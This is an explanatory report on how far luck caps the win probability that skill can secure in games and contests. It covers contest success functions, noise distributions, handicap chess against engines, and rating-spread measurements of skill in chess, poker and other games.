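# Luck as a limit on what skill can win in a contest

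## What it means for luck to limit skill

In a game that mixes skill with chance, the better player wins more often but not every time, and the size of that advantage varies enormously from game to game. An ordinary chess club player has almost no chance against a champion. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal puts the chance at about 1 in 24,000 for a player rated around 1100 against the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, rated 2853. (These are Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. The difference between two ratings predicts the result, but only crudely across so wide a gap.) If the same club player spends an evening playing poker against a professional, the professional is still the favourite, but the amateur often finishes ahead.

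Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017) compared many games using millions of recorded results. On their benchmark, which *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) summarises, poker involves about as much skill as chess would if a coin flip decided 75% of the games. In that version of chess, the club player would win about three games in eight, even against Carlsen. The benchmark describes a whole population of players, so it gives an idea of how much poker and chess differ but not of anyone's odds on a particular night.

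Here, a contest is any situation in which two or more sides compete for something and the result is a win or a loss. A player's win probability is the share of contests that player would win if the same contest were repeated many times. Skill is whatever a player brings that raises this probability when resources and starting position are equal. This condition excludes advantages such as an extra queen in chess, which would help any player. Luck, or noise, is the part of a result that the players' choices do not determine.

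Luck in this sense includes more than dice and cards. Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, object to the narrower view because it classes rock-paper-scissors with chess as a game without luck, although novices often beat experienced players at rock-paper-scissors. They take three sources of luck from the book *Characteristics of Games*, namely physical randomisers such as dice, simultaneous decisions, and variation in performance. Simultaneous decisions involve luck because a sensible rock-paper-scissors player shows each sign a third of the time, and so controls the odds but not which sign comes up. Variation in performance counts as luck because nobody chooses to overlook a good move. Gilbert and Wells add a fourth source, the draw of opponents.

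Variance measures how widely results scatter around their average. It is the average of the squared distances between each result and that average. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the original units. If the stronger player wins a dollar in 55% of rounds and loses a dollar in the rest, the average gain per round, called the edge, is 10 cents. The standard deviation is just under a dollar, about ten times the edge, so an onlooker learns almost nothing from a single round about who is better. In poker, this problem can persist over many games. According to *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance*, a poker player who is better than the opponent by one standard deviation of skill among players has only a 75% chance of having won more games after about a hundred of them.

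### Three limits that are easy to confuse

*Chess involves luck, and other propositions* (2019) retells a thought experiment called Rando-chess by Richard Garfield, who designed the card game Magic: The Gathering. Two people play a normal game of chess and then roll a die. If it comes up 1, the loser of the chess game wins. However well someone plays, their chance of winning can't exceed five in six, or about 83%. This is a hard cap, a win probability below 100% that no amount of skill can exceed in a single contest. Carlsen's chance of beating the club player would be limited to five in six, and the club player's chance would rise from 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 6 with no improvement in play. Rando-chess takes just as much skill as chess, since the right moves are the same, but skill raises a player's chance of winning by less.

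If pure chance settles a share *c* of the games, and each side wins half of those, the best possible win probability is 1 − *c*/2. In *Games of Chance vs. Games of Skill*, Bewersdorff uses the case where *c* is one half and the cap is 75%. He applies the rule in reverse for gambling law. If one ordinary player can beat another more than 75% of the time at a symmetric two-player game, chance settles less than half of it. Rando-chess fits the rule with *c* equal to one third, because reversing one result in six has the same effect as flipping a coin for two in six. The poker benchmark has *c* equal to three quarters, which gives a cap of 62.5%.

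The cap applies to a single contest and rises over a series of games. In a best-of-three match of Rando-chess, it is about 93%. Bewersdorff cites a 2012 case in which a United States court decided that skill predominates in poker over a long enough sequence of games, though not in a single one.

Noughts and crosses has no die to roll and no hard cap of this kind, but it does have a perfect-play limit, the result of the best possible play, beyond which more skill adds nothing. A careful child can learn never to lose, and every game between two players who have learned this is a draw. Human chess players are nowhere near the limit in their game. titotal gives the chess program Stockfish 14 an estimated rating of 3549, almost 700 points above Carlsen, and by the usual rating formula Carlsen would score about 2% against it.

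When players reach the limit of perfect play, their results can look exactly like luck. Bewersdorff describes two games in which a random draw settles half of the plays at once and the other half go on to a contest of pure skill, with colours assigned by lot. The contest is Go in one game and, in the other, the chess ending of king and rook against a lone king, which White always wins with a standard method. Chance enters both games in the same way, and between perfect players they are equivalent. But the more experienced player wins about 75% of the plays in the Go version and 50% in the rook version. Judged only by win records, the rook version would look like a lottery, although half of its plays go on to a contest of skill that both players have already mastered.

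No amount of skill can rescue some starting positions. A competent club player with a full set of pieces will beat a champion who has only a king and a few pawns. The game involves no chance, and the champion may know more about chess than anyone alive, but every available move loses. titotal tried to find how large a disadvantage skill can't overcome by playing Stockfish 14 with pieces removed from the program's side. Without its queen, the program lost about nine games in ten to a player rated around 1100. Without two bishops, it was roughly even. Without a rook, it was so dominant that titotal needed some 20 games to get a draw and about 30 more to get a win.

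The evidence is against reading a fixed threshold into these numbers. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that another chess program, in a version adapted to handicap play, began 31 slow games without a rook against players with an average rating of 2166. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The organisers also estimated that a player would need to be close to International Master strength, far above titotal's level, to break even in fast games against the queenless version. Fast games favour the machine, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. Still, titotal's experiment established only what Stockfish could do without a queen, and another program can do more.

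The opponent matters as much, and an advantage in resources is decisive only for a player good enough to use it. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth around a thousand rating points near International Master level and perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds, who give pieces away anyway.

### Luck to one player, information to another

A hard cap on what skill can win depends on results that nobody could have foreseen, so it matters whether more knowledge would have helped. Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty remains however much a player knows or reasons, while reducible (epistemic) uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as the player learns more. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates both with an unfamiliar coin. A thousand flips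 will show whether the coin is biased, but if it is fair, they will not help you predict the next flip.

A coin flip follows Newton's laws, so it is not random in any deep sense. Mahadevan and Yong's *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* explains why the results still come out so close to even. On a chart of every possible launch speed and rate of spin, with each point coloured by the side that lands up, heads and tails form alternating bands that get thinner as the toss gets more vigorous. People can't control a toss precisely enough to hit a single band, so their tosses spread across many of them and land about half heads and half tails. The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers build a mechanical flipper that does have this control, and Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reports his finding that a coin that starts in exactly the same way lands in exactly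 the same way.

A bettor who sees which side of a coin faces up before the flip has a small advantage. In *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) had 48 people make 350,757 flips, and the coin landed on its starting side 50.8% of the time. They estimate that over a thousand one-dollar bets, a bettor who sees the starting side would gain about $19 on average, while one who doesn't would gain nothing. The flippers knew the hypothesis, which the researchers admit is a weakness, though they think manipulation unlikely. Someone with a fast camera on the launch, and time to calculate before the betting closed, could in principle do much better.

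Roulette players have reduced the role of luck by measuring the wheel. A blind bet on a European wheel loses 2.7% on average, but casinos traditionally take bets while the ball is already moving. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, timed the rotations of the ball and wheel, fed the timings into a simple model of the motion, and got an expected gain of at least 18%. Fast measurement also works in rock-paper-scissors. Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa (2015), in *High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System*, built a robot hand whose camera reads the human hand every 2 milliseconds. The human needs about 60 milliseconds to form a sign; the robot starts about 30 milliseconds after the human does and forms the winning sign in the next 30. The paper reports timings but no tally of games, though the mechanism leaves the human little chance of winning. One could fairly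 object that the robot plays a different game because it moves second, but its ability to do so shows that the luck between two human players comes from the limits of human eyes.

Whether the coin's uncertainty is reducible depends on what information a player can gather. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, warn that the labels "reducible" and "irreducible" are not absolute, because a change of context can turn one into the other. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, makes this precise with an example. A hidden yes-or-no fact settles what happens at place B, but all the data come from place A, where the results are fair coin flips whatever the hidden fact is. A million more observations at A would not reduce the uncertainty about B, but one observation at B would remove it completely. Young distinguishes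 three categories: uncertainty that more of the same data removes, uncertainty that only a different source of data removes, and uncertainty that nothing removes. The coin's bias belongs in the first category, and the next flip belongs in the second for anyone with the right camera.

Calculation alone can sometimes remove the luck from a game. Gilbert and Wells borrow a game in which one player picks an eight-digit number and the other has ten seconds to name the digit of pi at that position. A human can only guess, but a computer with the digits in memory always answers correctly. The computer has the advantage because it can calculate more, not because it can observe more.

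In other cases, better instruments and more thought help only briefly. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* follows a ball bouncing between round disks, where any error in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more finely would extend the prediction by only four or five bounces, and nobody can measure or launch a pinball to within an atom anyway. This kind of limit is about as hard to overcome as any, whereas a camera can remove the limit on predicting a spinning coin.

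### The question, and the order of an estimate

People who disagree about the danger from a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, often disagree about how much luck limits skill in real conflicts. Some expect a much more intelligent side to win nearly every time, as the champion does at chess. Others expect chance to leave the weaker side a real share of the wins, as it does at poker.

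An estimate of the limit, for any contest, takes six steps:

1. Choose a formula, known as a contest success function, that turns each side's strength or effort into a win probability. Some of these formulas let the probability climb towards 100% as the gap in strength grows, and others level off below it.
2. Measure the luck from results. Duersch and colleagues start from a simple test: in a game of pure chance a player's past record has no power to predict the next result, so if it does predict it, skill plays a part.
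3. Count the rounds. A small edge that is invisible in one hand of cards can decide a long match.
4. Work out the best possible play, and how close the best players already are to it, since that is all the room a cleverer player has left.
5. Allow for the players' choice of risk. A side that expects to lose an ordinary game may prefer a wild one, and the stronger side has the opposite interest.
6. Apply the result to real conflict, where the sides seldom start equal and nobody can replay the war a thousand times to count the wins.

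## Choosing a formula for the chance of winning

The first step in estimating how far luck limits skill is to choose a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's probability of winning based on both sides' efforts. *Contest Functions*, a survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, requires only that the two probabilities add up to one and that a side's probability rise with its own effort and fall with its opponent's. Many formulas meet these conditions. Some that give similar results for even contests differ by factors of thousands in their estimates of how often a vastly stronger side would lose.

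Economists usually apply these formulas to effort, such as money spent or hours worked, while rating systems apply them to skill. The arithmetic is the same, so we use "strength" for both until we discuss players who choose how hard to try.

### Ratios, differences and noisy performances

The economist Gordon Tullock used the ratio form in 1980 to study rent-seeking, the spending of money to win favours such as a monopoly licence. If the two sides have strengths *x* and *y*, the first wins with probability

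xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

The exponent *r* sets how much strength counts. When *r* is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each side holds tickets in proportion to its strength, so a side ten times as strong as its opponent wins 10 times in 11, or 91%. The same side wins only 67% of the time when *r* is 0.3, and 99% when *r* is 2. When *r* is 0, both sides have an equal chance whatever their strengths, and as *r* grows without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 100%.

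Some contests work the same way as a raffle. Jia and colleagues describe a model by the economists Baye and Hoppe in which firms compete for a patent by running experiments. Each experiment produces an idea of random value, and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. If one firm runs ten experiments and its rival runs one, each of the eleven ideas is equally likely to be the best, so the first firm wins 10 times in 11. The ratio form with *r* = 1 therefore suits contests decided by the best of many independent tries.

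Because only the ratio matters, 10 against 1 gives the same chance as 1,000 against 100. Balart, Chowdhury and Troumpounis (2017), in *Linking Individual and Collective Contests through Noise Level and Sharing Rules*, call this property essential when strengths are measured in units such as money or time, since switching from euros to dollars shouldn't change anyone's chances. An awkward consequence is that a side that spends nothing is certain to lose to an opponent who spends a penny.

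Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected to that consequence and proposed a formula that depends on the difference between the two strengths:

1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − y)))

This is the logistic curve, and *k* plays the same role as *r* in the ratio form. A side that puts up no resistance keeps some chance of winning, or some share of the spoils. Hirshleifer thought this realistic because even an unopposed conqueror has trouble finding and carrying off everything. He also argued that in war the most valuable reinforcements are those that take an army from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. The logistic curve is steepest when the armies are equal, while the ratio form with *r* = 2 is steepest when the army is only 58% of the enemy's size. He advised using the ratio form where conditions are close to an idealised battle, on open ground with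 full information, and the difference form where there are refuges, poor information and tired victors. This was his judgement of what is plausible, and the evidence from actual battles comes later.

The Elo system used in chess is the best-known difference formula. For a player who is *D* points ahead, the expected result is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points gives 76%, 400 gives 91% and 800 gives 99%. Put in the 1,753 points that separate Carlsen from titotal's club player and the weaker side's chance comes out at about 1 in 24,000, which is where that figure came from. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, describe Elo as essentially a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have fitted to paired comparisons since 1952, with ratings that change as new results arrive. (Zermelo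 had the same model in 1929, but Bradley and Terry didn't know that.)

Elo's formula gives the same chances of winning for leads of 400 and 800 points as the ratio form gives for tenfold and hundredfold advantages at *r* = 1. They match because taking the logarithm of each side's strength turns the ratio form into the difference form. Choosing between the forms therefore means choosing a scale on which to measure strength. This choice hardly matters in chess, because skill has no natural unit and the rating scale is derived from results. Soldiers and dollars do have units, so the two forms give different chances of winning in contests fought with them.

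The third approach starts from performances. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, were interested in pay that depends on rank, as when two employees compete for one promotion. In their model each player's output is effort plus a random amount, and the higher output wins. Suppose the random amounts follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same standard deviation for both players. A player whose average output is one standard deviation higher wins about 76% of the time. A lead of two standard deviations wins 92%, and a lead of four wins 99.8%. (The opponent's luck varies too, so the gap between the two outputs has a standard deviation 1.41 times as large as each player's own. A lead of one is therefore only 0.71 on the scale that decides the winner.)

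The other two formulas also follow from this third approach. Jia and colleagues show that adding to strength noise from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random values) gives exactly the logistic curve. Multiplying strength by noise from an inverse exponential distribution gives exactly the ratio form. Choosing one of these formulas therefore means assuming a particular kind of luck.

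### How quickly upsets disappear

None of the three forms caps the chance of winning below 100%. With more noise, it takes a larger advantage to get near 100%, but a large enough advantage gets as close as you like. Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, extend this property to contests with a huge number of entrants, where everyone whose performance clears a cutoff wins. They require the chance of clearing any fixed cutoff to approach 100% as effort increases. Their version with added noise always meets this condition, but a real contest may not.

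In the ratio form, winning 99% of the time takes about a tenfold advantage with *r* = 2, a 99-fold advantage with *r* = 1, and an advantage of about 4.5 million to one with *r* = 0.3. Nobody would ever have an advantage that large in money or troops, so a very noisy contest with no hard cap on the chance of winning can look in practice like one with a cap. The perfect-play limit can also stop a player from reaching the strength the formula requires.

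The forms differ most in how quickly the weaker side's chances shrink as the stronger side's advantage grows. In the ratio form, the odds of an upset fall as a power of the advantage. Multiplying the advantage by ten cuts them tenfold at *r* = 1 but only twofold at *r* = 0.3. Under Elo, they fall exponentially, tenfold for every extra 400 points. With normal noise, they fall faster than exponentially. Increasing the lead from two to four standard deviations of each side's noise cuts the chance of an upset by a factor of about 34, and increasing it from four to eight cuts the chance by a further factor of about 300,000.

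In the table below, each player's noise has the same standard deviation in every column, so that only the shape of its distribution varies. The last column uses a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under the bell curve.

| Lead, in standard deviations of each player's noise | Chance of an upset, normal noise | Gumbel noise (the Elo curve) | Heavy-tailed noise |
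|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 22% | 17% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 7.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.23% | 0.59% | 0.75% |
| 8 | 1 in 130 million | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 1,100 |

Heavy-tailed noise produces the fewest upsets at small leads and by far the most at large ones. For a given standard deviation, a heavy-tailed distribution puts most results close to the average and gets its spread from a few enormous shocks. The results close to the average overturn fewer small leads, and only the shocks can overturn large ones.

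For a very strong player, the tails of the noise matter more than its size. Larger noise of the same shape requires a proportionally larger lead for the same chance of winning. If normal noise doubles, for example, a lead of eight gives the same chance as a lead of four did before. No fixed multiple of the lead makes up for a heavier tail. Normal noise would have to be about 1.8 times as large to match the heavy-tailed column at a lead of eight and about three times as large at a lead of sixteen, and the factor keeps growing with the lead.

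If the noise is bounded, a large enough lead in strength guarantees a win. For example, if each side adds the roll of one six-sided die to its strength, a lead of six always wins.

The tails are the least understood part of the curve. In *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, Ryvkin and Drugov (2020) found virtually no empirical research on how the shape of the shocks affects behaviour in tournaments. Studies of real tournaments treat the noise as a nuisance and don't estimate its distribution. Ryvkin and Drugov do point out that heavy tails are common in economic life, for example in the sizes of firms and the financial returns on inventions. So an estimate that rules out upsets by assuming normal noise depends on tails that almost nobody has measured.

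### Where a hard cap comes from

Jerdee and Newman build a hard cap like the one in Rando-chess into the logistic formula. With probability *c* the players toss a coin for the win, and otherwise they play a game of skill under the ordinary curve. The win probability is

c/2 + (1 − c) × (the logistic probability)

For an infinitely strong player the logistic part is 1, which leaves Bewersdorff's limit of 1 − *c*/2. When coin flips decide half the contests, the 75% cap corresponds to an Elo lead of about 191 points, so a perfect player would get the same results against a beginner as an ordinary player gets, in a game without coin flips, against someone rated 191 points lower. The caps for other shares look like this:

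| Share of contests that are coin flips | Best possible win probability | Elo lead with the same win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 920 |
| 10% | 95% | 512 |
| 33% (Rando-chess) | 83% | 280 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 75% (the poker benchmark) | 62.5% | 89 |

Jerdee and Newman use "luck" only for the share of contests decided as if by a coin flip. They don't count an ordinary upset, in which the weaker player happens to do better on the day, because a strong enough opponent would have made it vanishingly rare. This report uses the word for both, but the distinction matters because coin-flip contests keep the chance of winning below a fixed limit, while ordinary upsets let it rise slowly toward certainty as the skill gap grows. The mixture can also be described as a noisy performance model in which, in a share *c* of contests, the noise is so large that no lead can outweigh it.

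The same device works with other formulas. Balart and colleagues mix the raffle with a fair lottery. If half the weight goes to the lottery, a tenfold advantage wins 70% of the time and no advantage wins more than 75%. Levine and Mattozzi (2021), in *Success in contests*, take the most extreme case, in which the side with the higher effort wins with a fixed probability, whatever the size of its lead. They suggest an election with some chance of corruption as an example. If the fixed probability is 90%, a side that outspends its rival by one dollar has a 90% chance of winning, and spending more doesn't raise it.

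A formula can have a noise parameter without having a cap. Amegashie (2006), in *A contest success function with a tractable noise parameter*, proposed a variant of the ratio form for researchers who want to study how luck, as opposed to effort, affects behaviour. For two players, the chance of winning is

(x + α) / (x + y + 2α)

You can think of α as the number of raffle tickets each side gets regardless of effort. With α = 10, an effort of 10 against 1 wins only 65% of the time, compared with 91% in the plain raffle. But an effort of 100 against 1 wins 91% of the time, and 1,000 against 1 wins 99%. As *x* grows, the extra tickets become a negligible share of the total, and the probability tends to 100%. So Amegashie's parameter caps the chance of winning below 100% only if effort itself has a ceiling. If neither side can exert more than 10 units, the best possible chance is 20 tickets out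 of 30, or 67%, against an opponent who makes no effort. The parameter also makes the units of effort matter again. Multiplying both efforts by ten, from 10 against 1 to 100 against 10, raises the chance from 65% to 85%.

Draws don't cap the chance of winning either, at least in the usual formulas. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the ratio form with a third competitor, "Nature", whose strength never changes, and the contest is a draw whenever Nature wins. A side that keeps getting stronger will eventually be far stronger than both Nature and its human opponent.

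### When players choose how hard to try

So far the strengths have been fixed, but in most real contests people choose how much to put in, and the amount of luck affects that choice.

Suppose two players in the raffle form compete for a prize worth 100 to each and pay for their own tickets. By the standard solution, which Balart and colleagues set out, each spends 25. If a coin flip decides half of the contests, each spends 12.5, because a ticket matters only half as often. Without the coin flips, lowering *r* from 1 to 0.3 reduces each player's spending from 25 to 7.5. Between equal players, more luck simply weakens the incentive to try.

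Now suppose the prize is worth 100 to one player and 25 to the other. The first spends 16 and the second spends 4, so the first wins 80% of the time while spending less than it would against an opponent who also valued the prize at 100. Economists call this the discouragement effect. The weaker player sees little point in trying, so the stronger player doesn't need to try as hard.

Extra noise can partly undo this. If the prize is worth 100 to one player and 10 to the other, total spending is about 9.1 at *r* = 1. In a noisier contest, with *r* = 0.6, the total rises to 10.6. Both players spend more, because the underdog now has a good enough chance to justify spending more and the favourite has to respond. At *r* = 0.3 the usual effect of noise, which is to reduce spending, dominates and the total drops to 7.3.

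In the difference form the weaker side may give up entirely. Hirshleifer gives an example with *k* = 0.04 where the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first spends about 66 and the second spends nothing. The second still gets 6.7% of the prize on average, which is more than it could net by fighting. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, extended the analysis to any number of players and found that at most one makes any effort when noise is high or intermediate. Both sides may make no effort if it would raise their chances too little to be worthwhile. Levine and Mattozzi call such outcomes peaceful. These can't happen in the plain ratio form, where any spending against an opponent who spends nothing raises the chance of winning from 50% to 100%.

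The discouragement effect is a popular idea, and economists use it to argue for handicaps and other ways of making contests more even. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, show that it depends on the choice of model. They give an example with uniform noise in which making the players less equal raises total effort, because the stronger player adds more effort than the weaker one drops. The field evidence they list is also mixed. A star's presence seems to have lowered other competitors' performance in golf and chess but raised it in sprinting and swimming.

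Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2021), in *Simple Equilibria in General Contests*, identify conditions under which two players of different ability choose the same effort. A little extra effort changes the result only when the two performances would otherwise have been almost tied. Both players face the same chance of a near-tie, so both have the same reason to try harder. This holds when ability affects performance, but it can fail when the players value the prize differently, as in the examples above.

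With three or more players, the underdog may try harder than stronger players. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, find that stronger players put in more effort when only the winner gets a prize, and less when everyone except the last gets the same prize. In the second case, strong players are already fairly safe from coming last, while weak players have to work to avoid it.

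All this matters for measuring skill because a win rate mixes ability with effort. In the raffle example the keener player wins 80% of contests with no more ability than the opponent, just four times the stake. A gap in win rates shows a gap in skill only if both sides were trying about equally hard. (Players can also choose how much risk to take, which changes the odds in a different way and gets its own treatment later.)

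### How a wrong formula shows up in results

The simplest check is to group contests by the win probability the formula gave the favourite, then see how often the favourite won. If a hard cap exists and the formula leaves it out, the forecasts will look fine for close contests but too high for lopsided ones, where the actual win rate levels off while the predicted one keeps rising.

A formula with the wrong shape can appear to fit the results if its scale is also wrong. For example, a game in which half of the contests are coin flips and the rest follow the Elo curve can look much like a game with no coin flips in which each rating point counts for half as much.

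| Rating lead | Favourite's win rate, half coin flips | Favourite's win rate, no coin flips, half the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57.0% | 57.1% |
| 200 | 63.0% | 64.0% |
| 400 | 70.5% | 76.0% |
| 800 | 74.5% | 90.9% |
| 1,600 | 75.0% | 99.0% |

Telling these two formulas apart with any confidence would take something like 9,000 games between players 200 points apart, but only 30 between players 800 points apart. Jerdee and Newman faced this difficulty when they fitted their formula to real data. Most matches in sports and games are fairly even, so a large share of coin flips and a shallow slope explain the results about equally well, and the estimates of the coin-flip share are very uncertain. Mismatched contests, which would distinguish the two explanations, are more common among animals. In dominance contests among captive mice, the fitted curve rises steeply and then levels off well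 short of certainty, as it would under a hard cap.

Their way of comparing formulas is worth copying. They took 15 sets of results, from tennis to fights among hyenas, removed a random fifth of the contests from each, fitted every formula to the rest and scored its forecasts for the missing ones. The score rewarded confident correct forecasts and severely penalized confident wrong ones. The formula with both a coin-flip share and an adjustable slope did best or tied for best on every data set. For sports and games, the version without coin flips was often about as good. A version with coin flips but no slope, which treats any lead as equal to the largest, did much worse on every data set except the one for hyenas.

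The comparison depends heavily on how the formulas are scored. When Jerdee and Newman counted how often each formula picked the right winner, the differences between formulas shrank, and the version with no slope sometimes came out ahead. A formula can pick winners just by ranking the players in the right order, so this test can't show whether a favourite's true chance is 75% or 99%. A formula that does well on it may still be useless for finding a cap.

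Other tests use the patterns that each form rules out. Where strength has natural units, one can compare two contests, the second with both sides twice as strong. The ratio form implies the same odds in both, while the difference form implies that the odds are squared in the second, so that 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1. For noisy-performance models, Azrieli and Chambers offer a test that doesn't depend on the shape of the noise. If research grants are harder to win in one year than in another for applicants of one quality, they must be harder to win for applicants of every quality. Data that break this rule would count against any model in which entrants win by clearing a common cutoff.

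If the noise adds to strength, they also show that its distribution can be worked out from the win probabilities. With two players, the stronger one loses only when luck favours the opponent by more than the lead in strength, so the upset rate at each lead shows how often the noise is at least that large. In principle, this could replace the guess about tails with a measurement, but it requires many contests at every lead, including very large ones. With results only from leads of 200 points or less, both games in the table above would fit, and the forecast for a 1,600-point favourite could be 75% or 99%.

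## Measuring luck from results in games and sports

Few games have contests lopsided enough to reveal a hard cap on the better player's chance of winning, but records of many millions of ordinary contests show how much the better player's advantage is usually worth. One measure of luck starts from the spread of players' ratings, and another starts from the spread of teams' season records. Both assume that if skill counts for a lot, results will vary between players more than they would by chance alone.

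### The spread of ratings

Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017), in *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games*, rate everyone who plays a game and look at how widely the ratings scatter. In a game of pure chance, a sound rating system should leave everybody close to the starting value. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect a long list of results in date order, and give every player a rating of zero.
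2. Before each match, use the Elo formula to work out the score each player should expect. Afterwards, add *k* × (actual score − expected score) to each rating. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and *k* is the update size.
3. Run through the whole list again with other values of *k*. Keep the value whose forecasts come closest to the results, judged by the average squared error.
4. Leave out people who have played only a few matches, and take the standard deviation of the remaining ratings. The larger it is, the more room the game gives to skill.
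5. Do the same for a game whose share of luck you know, and compare the two.

If the update size, *k*, is large, ratings soon catch up with a player who is improving, but they also jump after every lucky win. Duersch and colleagues got the best forecasts with a *k* of 57 for chess, 5.7 for backgammon and 4.9 for poker. A favourite with a 100-point lead therefore gains about 20 points for a win at chess and fewer than 2 at poker. The best *k* also depends on how quickly people learn the game and how many matches the data include, so it is not a reliable measure of skill on its own.

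Even the best ratings forecast some games badly. On the researchers' scale, a forecaster who gives both players equal chances in every match has an error of 0.5. Ratings reduce the error to 0.395 in chess, excluding draws, but only to 0.495 in backgammon and 0.494 in poker. The error in poker might be even higher if players didn't seek out weak opponents. The average rating gap between poker opponents was five times the standard deviation of all poker ratings, compared with at most two and a half times in the other games.

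The standard deviation of a game's ratings does not by itself show whether the game depends mainly on chance, which courts need to know because many countries restrict such games by law. To define "mainly", the researchers replaced a random half of the results in their chess data with chance outcomes, in which either player was equally likely to win and draws were as common as in real games. They call this 50%-chess, and they class a game as mostly luck if its ratings have a smaller standard deviation than those of 50%-chess.

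*Skat and Poker* (2020), Heidelberg University's account of its study, covers more than four million games of chess, poker and the German card game skat. The standard deviation was over 170 for chess, 45 for 50%-chess, and no more than 30 for poker and skat. German courts class poker as a game of chance, which only licensed casinos may offer, and skat as a game of skill, but on this measure both depend more on luck than skill. The researchers also found more skill in Go than in chess, and far less in the card game Mau-Mau than in poker.

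The 2017 figures cover more games. They are slightly higher because Duersch and colleagues counted only players with at least 100 matches, while the later work includes players with 25 or more.

| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Expected score against someone one standard deviation weaker | Expected score of a top-1% player against an average one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 188 | 75% | 98% |
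| Tetris | 85 | 62% | 82% |
| 50%-chess | 56 | 58% | 76% |
| Rummy | 47 | 57% | 66% |
| Backgammon | 36 | 55% | 65% |
| Poker | 31 | 54% | 65% |
| Yahtzee | 29 | 54% | 61% |
| Crazy eights (Mau-Mau) | 27 | 54% | 59% |

Replacing half the chess results with coin flips cuts the spread from 188 to 56, which is less than a third, so dividing poker's 31 by chess's 188 doesn't give the percentage of skill in poker. The poker benchmark comes from adding coin flips to chess until its spread matched poker's, which happened when flips settled three quarters of the games. That share depends on which game stands for pure skill. Lambrecht (2020), in *Essays on Empirical Game Theory*, also tried an imaginary game in which the better player always wins, and matching poker then took 85% coin flips.

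The Tetris and Yahtzee results come from a website that gives both players the same sequence of pieces or dice rolls. Neither player can get better rolls than the other, yet Yahtzee ratings are less spread out than poker ratings. The same rolls may still make one player's gamble succeed and the other's fail, or the players may be about equally good, and the spread of ratings can't show which explanation is right.

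The method also cannot reveal a hard cap on win rates. In 50%-chess nobody can average more than 75%, but the fitted ratings follow the uncapped Elo curve, so they give a top-1% player 76% against an average player and the highest-rated player 95% against the lowest-rated. The procedure adds up many small rating gaps into large ones, and few matches are between players that far apart.

The spread depends heavily on the cutoff for including players. With everyone included, it drops to 123 for chess and 6 for poker, where the median player had played a single match. Ratings start at zero and move slowly, which narrows the spread. By a rough calculation, at poker's *k* of 4.9, a rating covers only about half the distance to its proper value in 100 matches. Luck widens the spread, because over the same 100 matches it would scatter the ratings of equally good players by about 18 points, and the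 procedure doesn't subtract this. The cutoff can also change the order of the games, since crazy eights has a wider spread than poker among all players but a narrower one among regulars.

In *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance*, Stefan Edelkamp objects that the Heidelberg method ignores which cards players are dealt and used little data from skat, a card game. He would give less credit for winning with a strong hand than with a weak one. That would identify good players sooner, but it wouldn't change how often the cards decide a game.

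### Why faster poker is luckier

Lambrecht (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker*, applied the same procedure to five kinds of two-player online tournament, in which both players pay the same entry fee and play until one has all the chips. Players get two private cards in Texas Hold'em and four in Omaha. "Hyper turbo" is the fast format. The last column compares a player at the top 1% mark with one at the bottom 1% mark.

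| Format | Starting chips | Entry fee | Standard deviation of ratings | Top 1% beats bottom 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, regular | 1,500 | $3.50 | 22.9 | 66.9% |
| Texas, hyper turbo | 500 | $3.50 | 5.4 | 54.4% |
| Texas, hyper turbo | 500 | $60 | 4.8 | 54.1% |
| Omaha, regular | 1,500 | $3.50 | 28.6 | 68.8% |
| Omaha, hyper turbo | 500 | $3.50 | 6.7 | 55.4% |

In regular Texas Hold'em, one of the best players beats one of the worst about two times in three, but in the fastest format only slightly more than half the time. Both formats have the same betting rules, including two forced bets, the larger of which starts at 20 chips and rises at fixed intervals. The regular stack of 1,500 chips covers 75 of these larger bets, while the fastest format's 500 chips cover only 25, so the match ends after far fewer hands. Players with short stacks also often bet everything before any shared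 cards are dealt, which leaves neither player any more decisions in that hand. The better player gains a little from each good decision, so with fewer decisions the advantage is smaller and the luck of the cards matters more.

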